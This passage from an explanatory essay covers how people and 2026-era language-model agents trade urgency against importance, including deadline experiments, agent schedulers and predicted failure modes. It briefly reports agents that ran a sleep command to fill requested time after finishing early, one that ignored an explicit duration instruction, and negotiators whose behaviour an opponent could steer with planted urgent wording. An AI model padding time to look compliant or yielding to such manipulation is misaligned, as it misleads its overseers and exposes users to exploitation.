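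Finally, both greedy rules need a single measure of payoff that covers survival as well as targets. In the three-aircraft mission, the aircraft itself had no value. Once it had destroyed the second target, the only remaining payoff was 4 units for completing the last phase, or 2% of the value of a target. A manager that maximises this payoff would give up a nearly certain safe return for even a small increase in the chance of destroying that target. If the aircraft's owners would object, the fault is in the payoff values they supplied, and a better scheduling rule would not correct it.

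## How people trade urgency against importance: the experiments

People also have to divide too little time among several goals, and psychologists have compared their choices with the best ones available. The findings seem to conflict, because people gave too much weight to urgency in some experiments and to importance in others.

### A deadline that should make no difference

*The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, 2018) describes people's tendency to choose an urgent task over a better-paid one even when the deadline gives them no reason to. Meng Zhu, a marketing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and two colleagues tested this in five experiments.

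In one experiment, described in a Washington Post article on ScienceAlert, volunteers chose between two tasks that involved writing product reviews. The reward was three small chocolates (Hershey's Kisses) for one task and five for the other. When the tasks differed only in their reward, almost everyone chose the five-chocolate task. The researchers told another group that the three-chocolate task had to be finished within 10 minutes and the five-chocolate task within 24 hours, and 31% of that group chose the three-chocolate task.

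Why We Buy, a marketing newsletter, reports 13.3% as the figure without the deadlines. The experiment involved 124 people, and the two percentages match 8 people out of 60 and 20 out of 64. If those were the groups, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. That is moderate evidence from one experiment, but the effect also appeared when the researchers paid people in money.

The deadline should not have affected the choice. The job took only three minutes, according to Government Executive's *'Urgency Bias' Is Killing Your Productivity* (2018), so 10 minutes was plenty. Someone who chose the better-paid task could also do it straight away. As time/utility functions, the lower-paid task is a step of height 3 that ends after 10 minutes, and the better-paid task is a step of height 5 that ends after 24 hours. The second curve is higher at every moment until it ends.

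Zhu lists several reasons why it can make sense to start with an urgent task. Important tasks are often harder and take longer, while urgent ones may bring rewards sooner and more reliably. People may also plan to do the urgent task first and the important one afterwards. The experiments were designed to exclude such reasons. The two tasks were equally easy, and Government Executive reports that people could do a task only once and that doing it didn't lead to more paid work.

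Earliest deadline first (EDF) works when there is time for both tasks, but these volunteers could choose only one, which amounts to a small overload. Some of them still seem to have followed deadline order.

In other experiments, people chose 12 cents over 16, or a $20 gift card over a $25 one. *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018), a Johns Hopkins press release, reports that the effect was weaker when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs at the moment of choice, and stronger among people who considered themselves generally busy. Zhu's explanation is that a short time limit draws attention to the time available and away from the reward. The effect of the reminder supports this, because the reminder gave people no new information and changed only what they were thinking about. The finding about busy people is weaker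 evidence, since it came from surveys and people who feel busy may differ in other ways.

A second paper by Zhu suggests another possible explanation. In its experiments, people judged a task harder when its deadline was further away, even if the deadline had nothing to do with the work. A 24-hour limit might therefore have made the better-paid task seem harder. But Ercolano reports that this effect weakened when the task was well defined, so it probably explains little of the choice between two short, identical jobs.

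### The Waterloo game

In *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Wu (2024) studied longer series of choices in which deadlines did matter. In each round of a computer game, players had 30 turns and a list of six tasks. Each task had a point value, a deadline and a length in turns. Players only chose what to do when and did no actual work. They played nine rounds, and their score in one randomly chosen round determined a bonus of up to $1. After each round, the game showed them their score and the best possible score.

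Wu varied the correlation between urgency and importance across nine rounds. In three, the tasks with the nearest deadlines tended to be worth the most, so urgency and importance rarely conflicted. In another three, the most urgent tasks tended to be worth the least. In the remaining three, deadlines and values were almost unrelated.

In the first experiment, every task took 5 turns. The deadlines always prevented players from finishing all six, and usually only four would fit. A smaller, invented example shows why neither urgency nor importance is enough in such a game:

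| Task | Points | Deadline (turn) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 |
| B | 200 | 10 |
| C | 300 | 12 |
| D | 250 | 15 |

A player who always takes the most urgent task does A and B, is then too late for C, and does D, for a total of 550. A player who always takes the most valuable task does C and D and is then too late for the others, for the same total. The best plan is to drop A and do B, C and D, for 750.

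When all the tasks have the same length and are available from the start, an agent can easily find the best plan. It goes through the tasks from most to least valuable, keeping each one that can be finished on time along with those already kept. It then does the kept tasks in order of deadline. In the example, this method keeps C, D and B and rejects A.

Wu recruited 320 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly divided them into two groups. "Planners" arranged the whole list of tasks and could change the order before submitting it. "Selectors" picked one task at a time and couldn't go back. Both groups could see the whole list from the start.

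| | Planners | Selectors |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of the best possible score | 90% | 81% |
| Preference for importance over urgency | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Correlation with the best order | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Correlation with urgency-first order | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Correlation with importance-first order | 0.25 | 0.34 |

For the second row, Wu estimated how strongly point values and deadlines each influenced a player's order and took the difference, so zero would mean equal weight. Both groups favoured importance, but selectors favoured it more strongly. The effect size r for the difference between the groups was 0.29 for scores, 0.28 for preference and 0.45 for closeness to the best order. Psychologists usually call an r of about 0.3 medium and one of 0.5 large.

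Wu also simulated players who followed a single rule. Always taking the most urgent task earned 85% of the best score on average, and always taking the most valuable one earned 82%. The typical selector earned 81%, and would have done slightly better by ignoring the points and going by deadlines. The typical planner did better than either rule. Planners did about equally well in all three kinds of round, while selectors scored about 4 percentage points more when the urgent tasks were also the valuable ones.

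Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the benefit of planning. Wu excluded 81 people who did worse than random choice in at least seven rounds. Because 57 of them were planners, this could have raised the planners' scores relative to the selectors'. The game also rejected any plan in which a task would be late, so planners had to correct such mistakes, while selectors got no comparable warning before they chose. This could partly explain why planners paid more attention to deadlines. Planning probably helped, but we can't be sure how much.

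### Switching between tasks

In Wu's second experiment, 603 people played as selectors, and 483 remained after similar exclusions. Some had to finish each task they started, while others could switch tasks after every turn. For some players every task took 5 turns, and for others the lengths ranged from 2 to 8 turns, with longer tasks worth more on average.

Players who had to finish each task earned an average of 80% of the best score, against 72% for those who could switch. Whether players could switch accounted for about 13% of the variation in scores. Those who could switch did so about 1.5 times a round, and those who switched more tended to earn less (r = −0.30). Preemption is useful to a real-time scheduler mainly because urgent jobs can arrive while another job is running. In this game, all the tasks were present from the start, so players gained nothing by leaving one half finished.

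Varying the task lengths had a smaller effect, reducing the average score from 78% to 75%. Players did not favor short tasks, although Wu had expected them to. They chose tasks more by total points than by points per turn, or value density. For example, a player might prefer an 8-turn task worth 320 points to a 4-turn task worth 240, although the shorter task earns 60 points a turn and the longer one 40. Deadlines had little influence. The correlation between the players' order and urgency-first order was 0.09 with equal lengths and −0.01 with varied ones.

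These results don't depend on the exclusions, because Wu found the same pattern in the full sample.

### Two crops and four models

Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, tried to describe such choices with formulas. Psychologists already had a model of how people divide their time between goals that share a deadline. It predicts that people will favour the goal that is due later, because a later deadline affects a goal only by making success seem more likely. Studies of motivation suggested the opposite, that people are more motivated by near deadlines.

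The researchers tested this with a simulated farm. Players had two crops and could water only one each week. The watered crop grew 6 cm on average, and the other stayed about the same height. Each crop had to be 180 cm tall at the end of its own growing season.

The four models that they compared use three facts about each goal: the distance still to go (d), the time it needs (TR) and the time available before its deadline (TA). All of them assume that a person judges the chance of success like this:

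E = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × (TA − TR)))

This expectancy, E, is 0.5 when the time available equals the time needed, and it approaches 1 as the spare time grows. The number γ determines how quickly E changes.

In each model, the person favours the goal with the higher utility, U, but the models differ in how they calculate it. Some base the value of working on a goal now on the distance to go, and others base it on time pressure (TR/TA). Some also discount goals with later deadlines by dividing that value by 1 + Γ × TA, where a larger Γ means stronger discounting.

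Suppose the first crop is due in 10 weeks and has 30 cm to grow, which takes 5 weeks of watering. The second is due in 30 weeks and has 90 cm to grow, which takes 15 weeks. The time pressure is then 0.5 for both. With invented values of 0.2 for γ and 0.1 for Γ, the four models give these utilities:

| Model | U | Crop due in 10 weeks | Crop due in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | d × E | 21.9 | 85.7 |
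| With discounting | d × E / (1 + Γ × TA) | 11.0 | 21.4 |
| With time pressure | (TR/TA) × E | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| With both | (TR/TA) × E / (1 + Γ × TA) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Only the model with both changes favours the crop with the nearer deadline here.

Of the 53 students in the first experiment, 48 finished. One crop always began at 90 cm with 30 weeks to grow. The other began at 30 to 150 cm with 10 to 50 weeks. When one crop's season ended before the other's, a new crop replaced it. This removed one good reason to start with the nearer deadline, which was that students would have more time for the other crop later.

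Across the 40,925 decisions analysed, when a crop had only a short distance to grow, players watered it more often if its deadline was near. This tendency weakened as the distance increased and reversed slightly for crops with 150 cm to grow. The reversal makes sense because growing 150 cm takes about 25 weeks of watering, so a crop with only 10 or 20 weeks left would almost certainly fail, though EDF would keep working on it.

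Three further experiments helped distinguish between the explanations. In the second experiment, the researchers changed the crops' growth rates to vary the deadline without changing the time pressure. They varied deadline and time pressure independently in the third, and deadline, distance and time pressure together in the fourth. Players generally favoured the nearer deadline, and the model with both time pressure and discounting explained their decisions best.

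Ballard and colleagues interpret the discounting as a tendency to value distant goals less. But the discounting term may also partly describe a sensible rule, because favouring the nearer deadline can be good scheduling. In the example, the first crop needs 5 weeks of watering in its 10 weeks, and so does each of the two 10-week crops that follow it. The second crop needs 15 weeks of watering in its 30. Together they need 30 weeks of watering in 30 weeks, so on average, watering in deadline order would just get them all done.

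### Too much urgency or too much importance?

The first two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Even with the deadlines, 69% of Zhu's volunteers chose the task that paid more. Without deadlines, 13.3% chose the task that paid less. If one person in five followed the deadline and the rest chose as people did without deadlines, about 31% would choose the lower-paying task, as Zhu found. In Wu's game, the same mix of people would favour importance on average.

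The two studies also measure mistakes against different standards. In Zhu's experiments the deadline was irrelevant, so any attention to it was too much. In Wu's game the deadlines determined which tasks a player could finish, so players could easily give them too little attention. Someone who always gave deadlines a little weight could appear too concerned with urgency in Zhu's experiments and too concerned with importance in Wu's game.

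Something about the game may still have made people care less about urgency. Hidden deadlines can't be the reason, because people could see the deadlines in both studies. Seeing all the tasks in advance doesn't explain the difference either, since Zhu's volunteers knew both of their options, and Wu's selectors could see the full list but still favoured importance. Unlike the selectors, the planners could also rearrange the list.

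The prominence of the payoffs is a better explanation. People knew the rewards in both studies, but Wu's players were told to earn as many points as possible, received a bonus based on points, and saw the best possible score after every round. Wu suggests that this emphasis may have drawn attention away from deadlines. Zhu's reminder experiment supports this idea, since drawing attention to payoffs weakened the effect of urgency. The farm experiments also fit, but they are weaker evidence. They varied deadlines, distances and time pressure but not how much each crop was worth, so players had no difference in value to consider.

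Wu also suggests that the rewards in Zhu's experiments were too similar for people to care about the difference, whereas tasks in the game ranged from about 50 to 450 points. The difference may have been too small in proportion, since the better gift card was worth only a quarter more, but it wasn't too small in dollars, because the $5 between the cards was more than the largest bonus in the game. Wu further suggests that deadlines felt remote because the tasks were imaginary. The farm experiments count against this, because players still favoured near deadlines even though those crops were imaginary too.

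Ballard's best model can't explain both results without changes. It multiplies time pressure by the goal's importance. If importance is proportional to the number of chocolates, the urgent review scores 3 × 3/10 = 0.9 and the better-rewarded one scores 5 × 3/1440, or about 0.01. Discounting would widen the gap and expectancy could not close it, so almost everyone should have chosen the urgent review, but fewer than a third did. The model was built for repeated choices between goals that need continued work, and it seems to give urgency far too much weight in a single choice between short tasks.

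Wu's game did not reproduce the mere urgency effect, but it was too different from Zhu's experiments to count as a replication. A more direct test would give players two tasks but time for only one, and vary how prominently the game displays the points.

### The Eisenhower matrix

The matrix named after US President Dwight Eisenhower sorts tasks into four boxes by whether they are urgent and whether they are important. According to ScienceAlert, it is based on a saying attributed to him: "The urgent are not important, and the important are never urgent." The matrix includes a box for tasks that are both, which the saying, taken literally, rules out.

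Wu recommends a similar method of listing tasks and scoring each one for urgency and importance. The planners' results partly support this, but they worked with exact deadlines and point values rather than four boxes. Zhu is more doubtful. She told Government Executive that people often answer a message before they have sorted it into any box, so the matrix can't protect them from the urge to respond.

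The matrix also leaves out how long each task takes and whether all the tasks fit into the time available. The alert in the earlier example counts as urgent but unimportant whether it takes 1 hour or 5, but it should go first if it takes 1 hour and be dropped if it takes 5.

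## Two 2026 tests of language models: sensing a deadline and scheduling for others

Language models produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers now build agents around them that negotiate, write software and run errands, often with a time limit. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer the time from what it reads. Two studies from 2026 tested how well language models cope with deadlines, one by giving them a deadline to meet and the other by having a model adjust the settings of a scheduler that served other programs' jobs.

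### A negotiation against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) paired two copies of the same model, one as a hiring manager and the other as a job candidate. The two had to agree on seven issues, including salary, start date and holidays, and each had a private table of points.

The two sides had opposing interests on salary, but both could gain by trading concessions on other issues. The manager earned up to 4,000 points for an early start date and up to 1,200 for giving no holiday. The candidate earned up to 4,000 for ten days' holiday and up to 1,200 for a late start. If each side got its way on the issue worth more to it, they earned 8,000 points in total, compared with 5,200 if they met halfway on both.

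Either side could accept the latest offer, make another, or leave for an outside offer worth 4,500 points. The time limit was 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time the model took to reply plus the time it would take to speak the message at 150 words a minute. Both agents knew this rule, but neither had a clock.

The main experiments used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT in November 2025.

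| What the agents learned about the limit | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| The time limit, stated once at the start | 4% |
| The time limit, plus the seconds left at every turn | 32% |
| The time limit, plus a bare reminder at every turn to act with urgency | More than with the countdown |
| A limit of 5 to 9 messages instead of a time limit | 98–100% |

The countdown mainly made agents more likely to accept an offer, raising the odds of acceptance more than sixfold after allowing for the time limit and the value of the offer. It hardly changed the offers. With or without it, the first offer was worth about 20,000 points on average to the two sides together, compared with 9,000 for their outside offers. The last offers were worth slightly less than the first, so further bargaining didn't improve the deal for the pair, though it may have moved points from one side to the other.

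The agents probably had enough time to agree. When they could send only five messages, 99% of the pairs reached a deal. With a time limit stated once, they exchanged 6.7 messages on average and were usually still bargaining when the time ran out.

### Tracking time or acting on it

Sehgal and colleagues conclude from the results under message limits that the model can reach a deal. They suggest that under a time limit it either doesn't track elapsed time or tracks it but doesn't act on it. They call the comparison imperfect because a long message uses up no more of a message limit than a short one.

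The agents could have worked out much of the elapsed time by counting words. Without the countdown, the average negotiation contained 627 words, which take about 250 seconds to speak at 150 words a minute. The average limit was 300 seconds.

In May 2026 the researchers tested this by telling agents to estimate, before every move, how much time had passed and how much remained. The agents still had no clock. The researchers also repeated the two original conditions, because the models' results had drifted since the first experiments.

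| Model | Limit stated once | Own estimate at every turn | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest could adapt to the deadline without a clock but rarely did so unprompted. GPT-5-mini gained nothing from the instruction. When the researchers removed the speaking delay, it reached a deal at least 95% of the time without the instruction and only 21% to 60% of the time with it. The extra calculation may have used up the time, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

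Repeating the original limit at every turn helped much less than the countdown. It raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 2% to 7%, while the countdown raised it to 23%. The countdown therefore does more than remind an agent that a deadline exists. We still can't tell whether the model's own estimates of the remaining time were accurate. Being told to work out the time might make an agent more willing to settle, whatever estimate it reaches. Comparing the estimates with the true time would help to separate this effect from the effect of knowing how much time is left.

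The effect of the countdown also varied between models. In the original experiments it raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72%, but it made a statistically significant difference in only five of the ten model configurations. Some of the others almost never reached a deal, so their results are little help in judging the countdown's effect. GPT-5 produced about 1,800 tokens of private reasoning per message, which left time for only two or three messages. Like the drone's planner, it used up the time it needed for acting. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes a similar result from Gaia2, a set of tests with a simulated clock, where models set to reason longer did worse on time-sensitive tasks.

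### Who sets the urgency

The bare reminder did not tell the agents how much time was left. They received it at every turn, including the first, when they might have had six minutes. They still made more deals with it than with an exact count of the seconds left. For this model, the wording of the input seems to have mattered more than the time available.

A real-time scheduler works out a job's urgency from its deadline and a clock, so labelling a job urgent doesn't make it more urgent. In the nursery, a nanny's signal could only get a problem considered, and the nursemaid then judged its urgency. In the negotiation, a phrase was enough to change the agent's behaviour directly, so whoever writes that phrase has some control over how quickly the agent settles.

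Sehgal and colleagues wrote the reminder themselves and attached it to the other side's messages. In a real negotiation the other side could write it, much as a salesperson tells a customer that an offer ends tonight. The researchers didn't test whether an agent would discount such a claim from its opponent, or whether the reminder would make an agent settle too early when it had hours to spare. Acting urgently was usually right in their experiment, because time was short and the early offers were good.

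*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) had already reported that nearly all the models it tested gave shorter answers when the question included urgent wording. Their accuracy hardly changed on easier questions, and five of the six models became more accurate on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Models can also ignore urgency when they should respond to it. *MortalMATH* (2026) tested how models respond when a user asks for help with a maths problem while describing a life-threatening emergency. In the most urgent cases, Llama-3.1-8B declined to continue with the maths nearly 80% of the time, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-nano generally kept solving the problem. These are small models, and larger ones may behave better. But the emergency was both more urgent and more important than the maths, so the two goals were easy to rank, and a model that solved the problem had failed to rank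 them correctly.

*ChronoState* (2026) proposes feeding elapsed time to a model through a hidden channel instead of the visible prompt, to help the model judge whether old information is still usable. Such a channel might also make the model harder for others to hurry, because they couldn't change the time by sending a message. The model could still respond to urgent language in the message, though.

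### Estimating and filling time

An agent with several goals also needs to know how long its own work will take. The overload schedulers described earlier depend on such estimates, and language models have been poor at making them. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The models often predicted times that would be reasonable for a person doing the task.

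Suppose an agent has the 1-hour alert due in 2 hours and the 6-hour report due in 10, and it overestimates how long each will take by a factor of six. It predicts 6 hours for the alert and 36 for the report, so an admission test would reject both, although the agent has time for both.

If every estimate were too long by the same factor, the agent could still order its tasks by length. Garikaparthi tested this ordering with pairs of tasks in which the one that looked harder took less time. GPT-5 identified the longer task in only 2 of 11 pairs, so it seems to have judged time by apparent difficulty. In longer tasks with software tools, the models' predictions were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10.

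More recent models can do better when they have a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks, including programming, web research and scientific work. They asked each agent to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. All the agents could check the time.

| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in working time when the request was 16 times longer |
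|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |

Astra followed the requests far more closely than the other two. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, although it used much more of the extra time on open-ended tasks.

Working for exactly an hour is a different skill from finishing within an hour. Fable disobeyed an explicit instruction, but an agent with other goals waiting is often right to stop when it has finished. An agent that followed the request didn't always do useful work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish early and then ran a sleep command.

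These models still depended on outside information about time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked them how long a completed run had taken. When the researchers removed the time cues from the record, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. The models' predictions before starting a run were still mostly too long. A current agent with a clock may therefore avoid the negotiators' mistake, but a scheduler shouldn't rely on an agent's forecast of its own running time.

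### Scheduling for self-driving cars

In the other 2026 study, the language model did not handle individual deadlines. Self-driving cars can send some of their computing to servers near the road. These computing jobs are a simple case of mixed criticality. Some, such as detecting obstacles, are time-critical, because a late result may be unsafe. Others, such as updating a map, are "best-effort", and a late result is only a nuisance.

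Zakerian (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, simulated 60 sets of 200 jobs, with 120 time-critical jobs in each. The scheduler is a "windowed contract net", named after a 1980 method in which computers bid for work:

1. It collects jobs in order of arrival until it has a window of 40.
2. It sorts the window, putting every time-critical job first and using deadline order within each class.
3. It announces the jobs in that order. For each one, every server bids the earliest time at which it could finish.
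4. The job goes to the server with the earliest bid that meets the deadline. If no bid does, the scheduler drops the job.

A time-critical job finished on time counts for 2 points and a best-effort job for 1. These weights apply only when scoring the results. The sorting step puts a time-critical job ahead of any number of best-effort jobs.

| Scheduler | Time-critical jobs on time | Best-effort jobs on time | Average score |
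|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed contract net | 90.2% | 73.1% | 274.9 |
| Deadline order with a random suitable server | 84.6% | 85.4% | 271.3 |
| Genetic algorithm, the best of the standard methods | 83.8% | 81.8% | 266.5 |

The contract net finished about eight more time-critical jobs per set and seven fewer best-effort ones than the genetic algorithm, which improves priorities by trial and selection. The contract net's best-effort rate was the lowest of all the schedulers compared.

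The weighting matters more when the contract net is compared with the scheduler that takes jobs in deadline order and assigns them to random servers. The contract net finished about seven more time-critical jobs but ten fewer best-effort jobs, so it scores higher only if a time-critical job counts for more than about 1.5 best-effort ones. That seems reasonable for obstacle detection, but somebody has to choose that weighting for the scheduler.

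Zakerian also tested which parts of the method produced the gain. The bidding added almost nothing, since a plain sorted list with the same window completed 89.6% of the time-critical jobs. Most of the gain came from the window and the sorting. With a window of 40, plain deadline order completed 85.1% of the time-critical jobs and 84.5% of the others. Putting time-critical jobs first raised the first figure to 89.6% but lowered the second to 73.1%, so the sorting mostly moved capacity from one class to the other.

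The benefit of the window is probably overstated. The same sorted list completed 94.2% of the time-critical jobs with a window of 200, which covers a whole set of jobs. A real scheduler with that window couldn't start the first job until the last one had arrived, and many deadlines would presumably pass during the wait. But the published formula for finishing times leaves out this wait and lets a job start as soon as it reaches a free server. The simulated scheduler therefore seems to have used information about jobs that had not yet arrived. Zakerian acknowledges that the window accounts for part of the lead, but maintains that it doesn't provide information about future jobs. Without a window, putting time-critical jobs first completed only 80.9% of them, fewer than the genetic algorithm did.

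### What the language model added

Zakerian then placed Claude Haiku, a lightweight language model, above this scheduler. Once per window, the model received a summary of the servers' loads and recent missed deadlines, and chose settings such as how to break ties and when to give up on best-effort jobs. In the full version, it also reviewed the ordering rule after every second window. It never assigned jobs itself. The drone's software divided its work similarly.

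For comparison, Zakerian also used a bandit to choose the settings. This simple learning program tries options and comes to favour those that work.

When jobs arrived at a steady rate, neither the language model nor the bandit improved on fixed settings. Neither helped when a server failed, because the scheduler already sent jobs to whichever server could finish them soonest. The language model helped only when 40 extra time-critical jobs with tight deadlines arrived partway through a run. It raised the share of time-critical jobs completed from 75.7% to 76.3%, while the bandit made no difference.

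The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but amounts to about one extra job per run. The best possible schedule would have completed about 83%, so the model achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

Each run called the model 27 times, and each call took 3 seconds on average. Zakerian notes that at realistic arrival rates the reply would come too late for the window it was meant for, and the scheduler would have to keep its previous settings. The experiments used stored replies and measured the delay separately, so the gain of half a percentage point seems to depend on the settings arriving in time. A more capable model might choose better settings but also take longer to reply. On this evidence, a designer should get the simple rules right before adding a language model.

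### Several tasks at once

More recent tests give agents several tasks and let them organise the work. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent a stream of computing tasks to five agent systems, built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. In the harder version, 20 tasks arrived over an hour, and the agent had four hours to complete them on one shared machine.

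Every system did worse when it handled the tasks together than when it handled them separately. Claude Opus 5 fell from 75.5% to 62.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 58.1% to 35.4%. Most of the drop came from poor organisation rather than wrong answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on one task at a time and never started 48% of them.

As with the cars, a simple fixed rule did almost as well as an agent's own judgement. GLM-5.3 scored 44.4% when it organised its own work, 42.8% when a separate program kept two tasks running at once, and 28.6% when the program ran one task at a time.

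Zhu and colleagues point out that their tasks have no individual deadlines, values or priorities, and that the system hands them out in order of arrival. The test therefore measures whether an agent takes on enough work, but not whether it chooses the right task first. An agent could do well on it and still handle the alert and the report in the wrong order.

Interruptions also make tasks harder for agents. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that delegate parts of a task to helpers and keep working while they wait. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, completed on average 26.0% of the tasks when the helpers' results arrived one at a time during the work, and 29.7% when all the results arrived together at the end. An interrupting result may be out of date, a duplicate or a reason to redo earlier work, and the agent has to work out which. In a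 test of three models, telling them to rebuild the whole plan after every result raised their score for handling these interruptions by only about 3 points out of 100.

### What an agent operating system would rank by

Several groups have proposed agent operating systems, which would share computing time, money and tools among agents much as an ordinary operating system shares a processor among programs. Their schedulers would use different ranking criteria.

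Jianshu She's *AgentRM* (2026) ranks work mainly by who is waiting for it. Messages from users go first, then jobs for other agents, then background work. Long-running jobs move down in rank, and a periodic boost keeps them from starving. The paper cites a case in which background tasks took every slot and blocked a user message for more than six hours. The message's high priority made no difference because no slot became free.

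In simulations under normal load, this scheduler cut the 95th-percentile delay from 70 seconds to 4.5 seconds. An ordinary priority queue did no better than serving jobs in order of arrival, which suggests that the gain came mainly from clearing stuck jobs rather than from better ranking. The simulation assumed that half of the stuck jobs would succeed on a second attempt.

Other designs favour short jobs. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for coding agents, limits how many run at once and draws on two rules from operating systems, priority queues and shortest job first. *Presage* (2026) uses predicted running times. In its tests on a mixture of short and long agents, the best existing scheduler averaged nearly twice as long per job as an ideal one given every running time in advance. Serving short jobs first reduces the average wait but ignores each job's value, which is why the simulated aircraft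 that planned its shortest jobs first missed both targets.

Running times are hard to predict because an agent decides what to do as it goes. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, note that no one knows in advance how many steps an agent will take or how many tokens it will use. They want the operating system to limit how long an agent can plan, because they don't think agents can guarantee such a limit themselves. A real-time system can do something similar by reserving a fixed share of a processor for an unpredictable task.

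*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes the broadest ranking. Its scheduler would aim for the most progress towards goals per unit of cost, a quick response to urgent events, and fairness between agents and customers. It would also consider each agent's priority class, budget, dependencies and risk. It could then give an agent a limited period of reasoning, start a tool, ask for human approval or suspend the agent.

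This list separates urgency from importance but doesn't show how to weigh them against each other. Progress per unit of resources used resembles value density, which can put the long report ahead of the short alert even when there is time for both. It is also harder to measure, since an agent may work on a goal for hours before anyone can tell whether it has made progress.

Sharma and Shah also require scheduling decisions to depend on observable facts and budgets, never on an agent's internal reasoning. This bears on the negotiators' weakness, because an agent couldn't move up the queue by persuading itself that its goal was urgent. But the rule would not stop someone from sending a false alarm, so the scheduler would also need a trustworthy source for its deadlines and urgent events.

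## Failures that scheduling theory predicts for AI agents with many goals

The cases so far point to six ways an AI agent with many goals could fail. The table labels the evidence for each as seen in AI agents, seen only in other systems, or derived from theory alone. Most have two labels because researchers have observed only part of the pattern in agents.

| Failure | What an observer would notice | Evidence |
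|---|---|---|
| Inversion | A vital goal stands still while middling ones finish | Simple blocking seen in AI agents; the full pattern seen only in other systems |
| Starvation | Checks, maintenance and reports fall further behind while dated work gets done | Long waits seen in simulated agents; neglect of undated goals derived from theory alone |
| Collapse under overload | Many goals finish slightly late, or stop when nearly complete | Domino effect seen only in other systems; breaking rules under pressure seen in AI agents |
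| Thrashing | Activity rises while completions fall | Seen in servers that run AI agents; for an agent's own goals, mostly theory |
| Deadlock | Several agents or tasks sit idle, each waiting for another | Seen in AI agents |
| Inflated urgency | More and more tasks arrive marked urgent, with no change in their deadlines | Yielding to urgent wording seen in AI agents; competition between senders derived from theory alone |

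### A vital goal behind a minor one

The Pathfinder failure can happen to an agent with a login in place of the lock. Suppose the agent has to pay an invoice by noon, and the bank's website allows one login at a time. A subagent, a helper that the agent started earlier, is logged in to tidy up old records and needs one more minute. But subagents have to queue for the language model, and medium-priority jobs keep going ahead of this one. The subagent can't finish and log out, so the payment waits.

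Agents have already run into simple blocking. A collection of problem reports from six agent frameworks includes one about a user's message that waited more than six hours for a slot. This was priority inversion in the broad sense, since background work held up a high-priority message, but no medium-priority task prolonged the delay. In another report, subagents that had finished their work kept their slots for more than 11 minutes, and new requests queued until someone intervened. Priority inheritance couldn't have helped, because finished subagents have no work left to speed up. In such cases, the system has to take back the slots.

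*ClashBench* (2026) contains 268 test cases of this simple kind. In each one, a running task occupies something that a requested task needs, such as a network port or a meeting room. Because each case has only two tasks, the test can show how an agent treats a task that is in its way, but not whether medium-priority tasks would prolong the wait.

The full pattern could arise in *HiveMind*, a scheduler for coding agents. It runs tasks in priority order, from critical to low, but holds each task until the tasks it depends on have finished. The published rule doesn't pass a task's priority on to the tasks it is waiting for. If a critical task depends on a low-priority one, every normal task can run before either of them. This is a deduction from the rule, and the system's tests don't cover it.

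*Unfair by design* (2026), which describes a scheduler for databases with both quick and long-running work, reports a recent case of priority inversion. Its standard mixture of work produced no lasting inversion, so the paper adds a small test in which a background task holds a lock, a time-sensitive task waits for it, and other work keeps the processor busy. Under the existing Linux schedulers, the other work caused a severe inversion. The pattern still occurs, but it seems to need an unlucky combination of tasks.

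With priority inheritance, the subagent in the example would have the payment's priority until it logged out. But the scheduler needs a record of who is logged in, which an agent's tools may not provide. A limit on overtaking doesn't require that record, and OpenClaw, a framework for agents that answer chat messages, has such a limit. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a new foreground job can jump ahead of normal jobs that arrived up to 15 seconds earlier and background jobs that arrived up to 30 seconds earlier. It has to stay behind anything older, so new arrivals can't delay a waiting job forever. OpenClaw doesn't interrupt a turn that has started, though, so one long turn can still hold up the rest.

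### Goals without a deadline

OpenClaw's limit is a form of aging, in which a task's rank rises as it waits. Aging is a standard remedy for starvation, which mainly threatens goals that have no deadline. Checking finished work, maintaining files and reporting to a supervisor are worth doing but seldom due at a particular hour, so they rank last under earliest deadline first (EDF). If tasks with deadlines take 95% of an agent's time, an hour of checking takes about 20 hours to finish. If they take all of its time, the checking never happens, which is likely for an agent whose users give it something new to do whenever it seems idle.

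Such goals may be more urgent than they look. An untested backup matters on the day the disk fails, but nobody knows when that will be. A scheduler can represent this risk as a slope, as it could for the unlocked bicycle, so that each day's delay in testing the backup counts as a loss.

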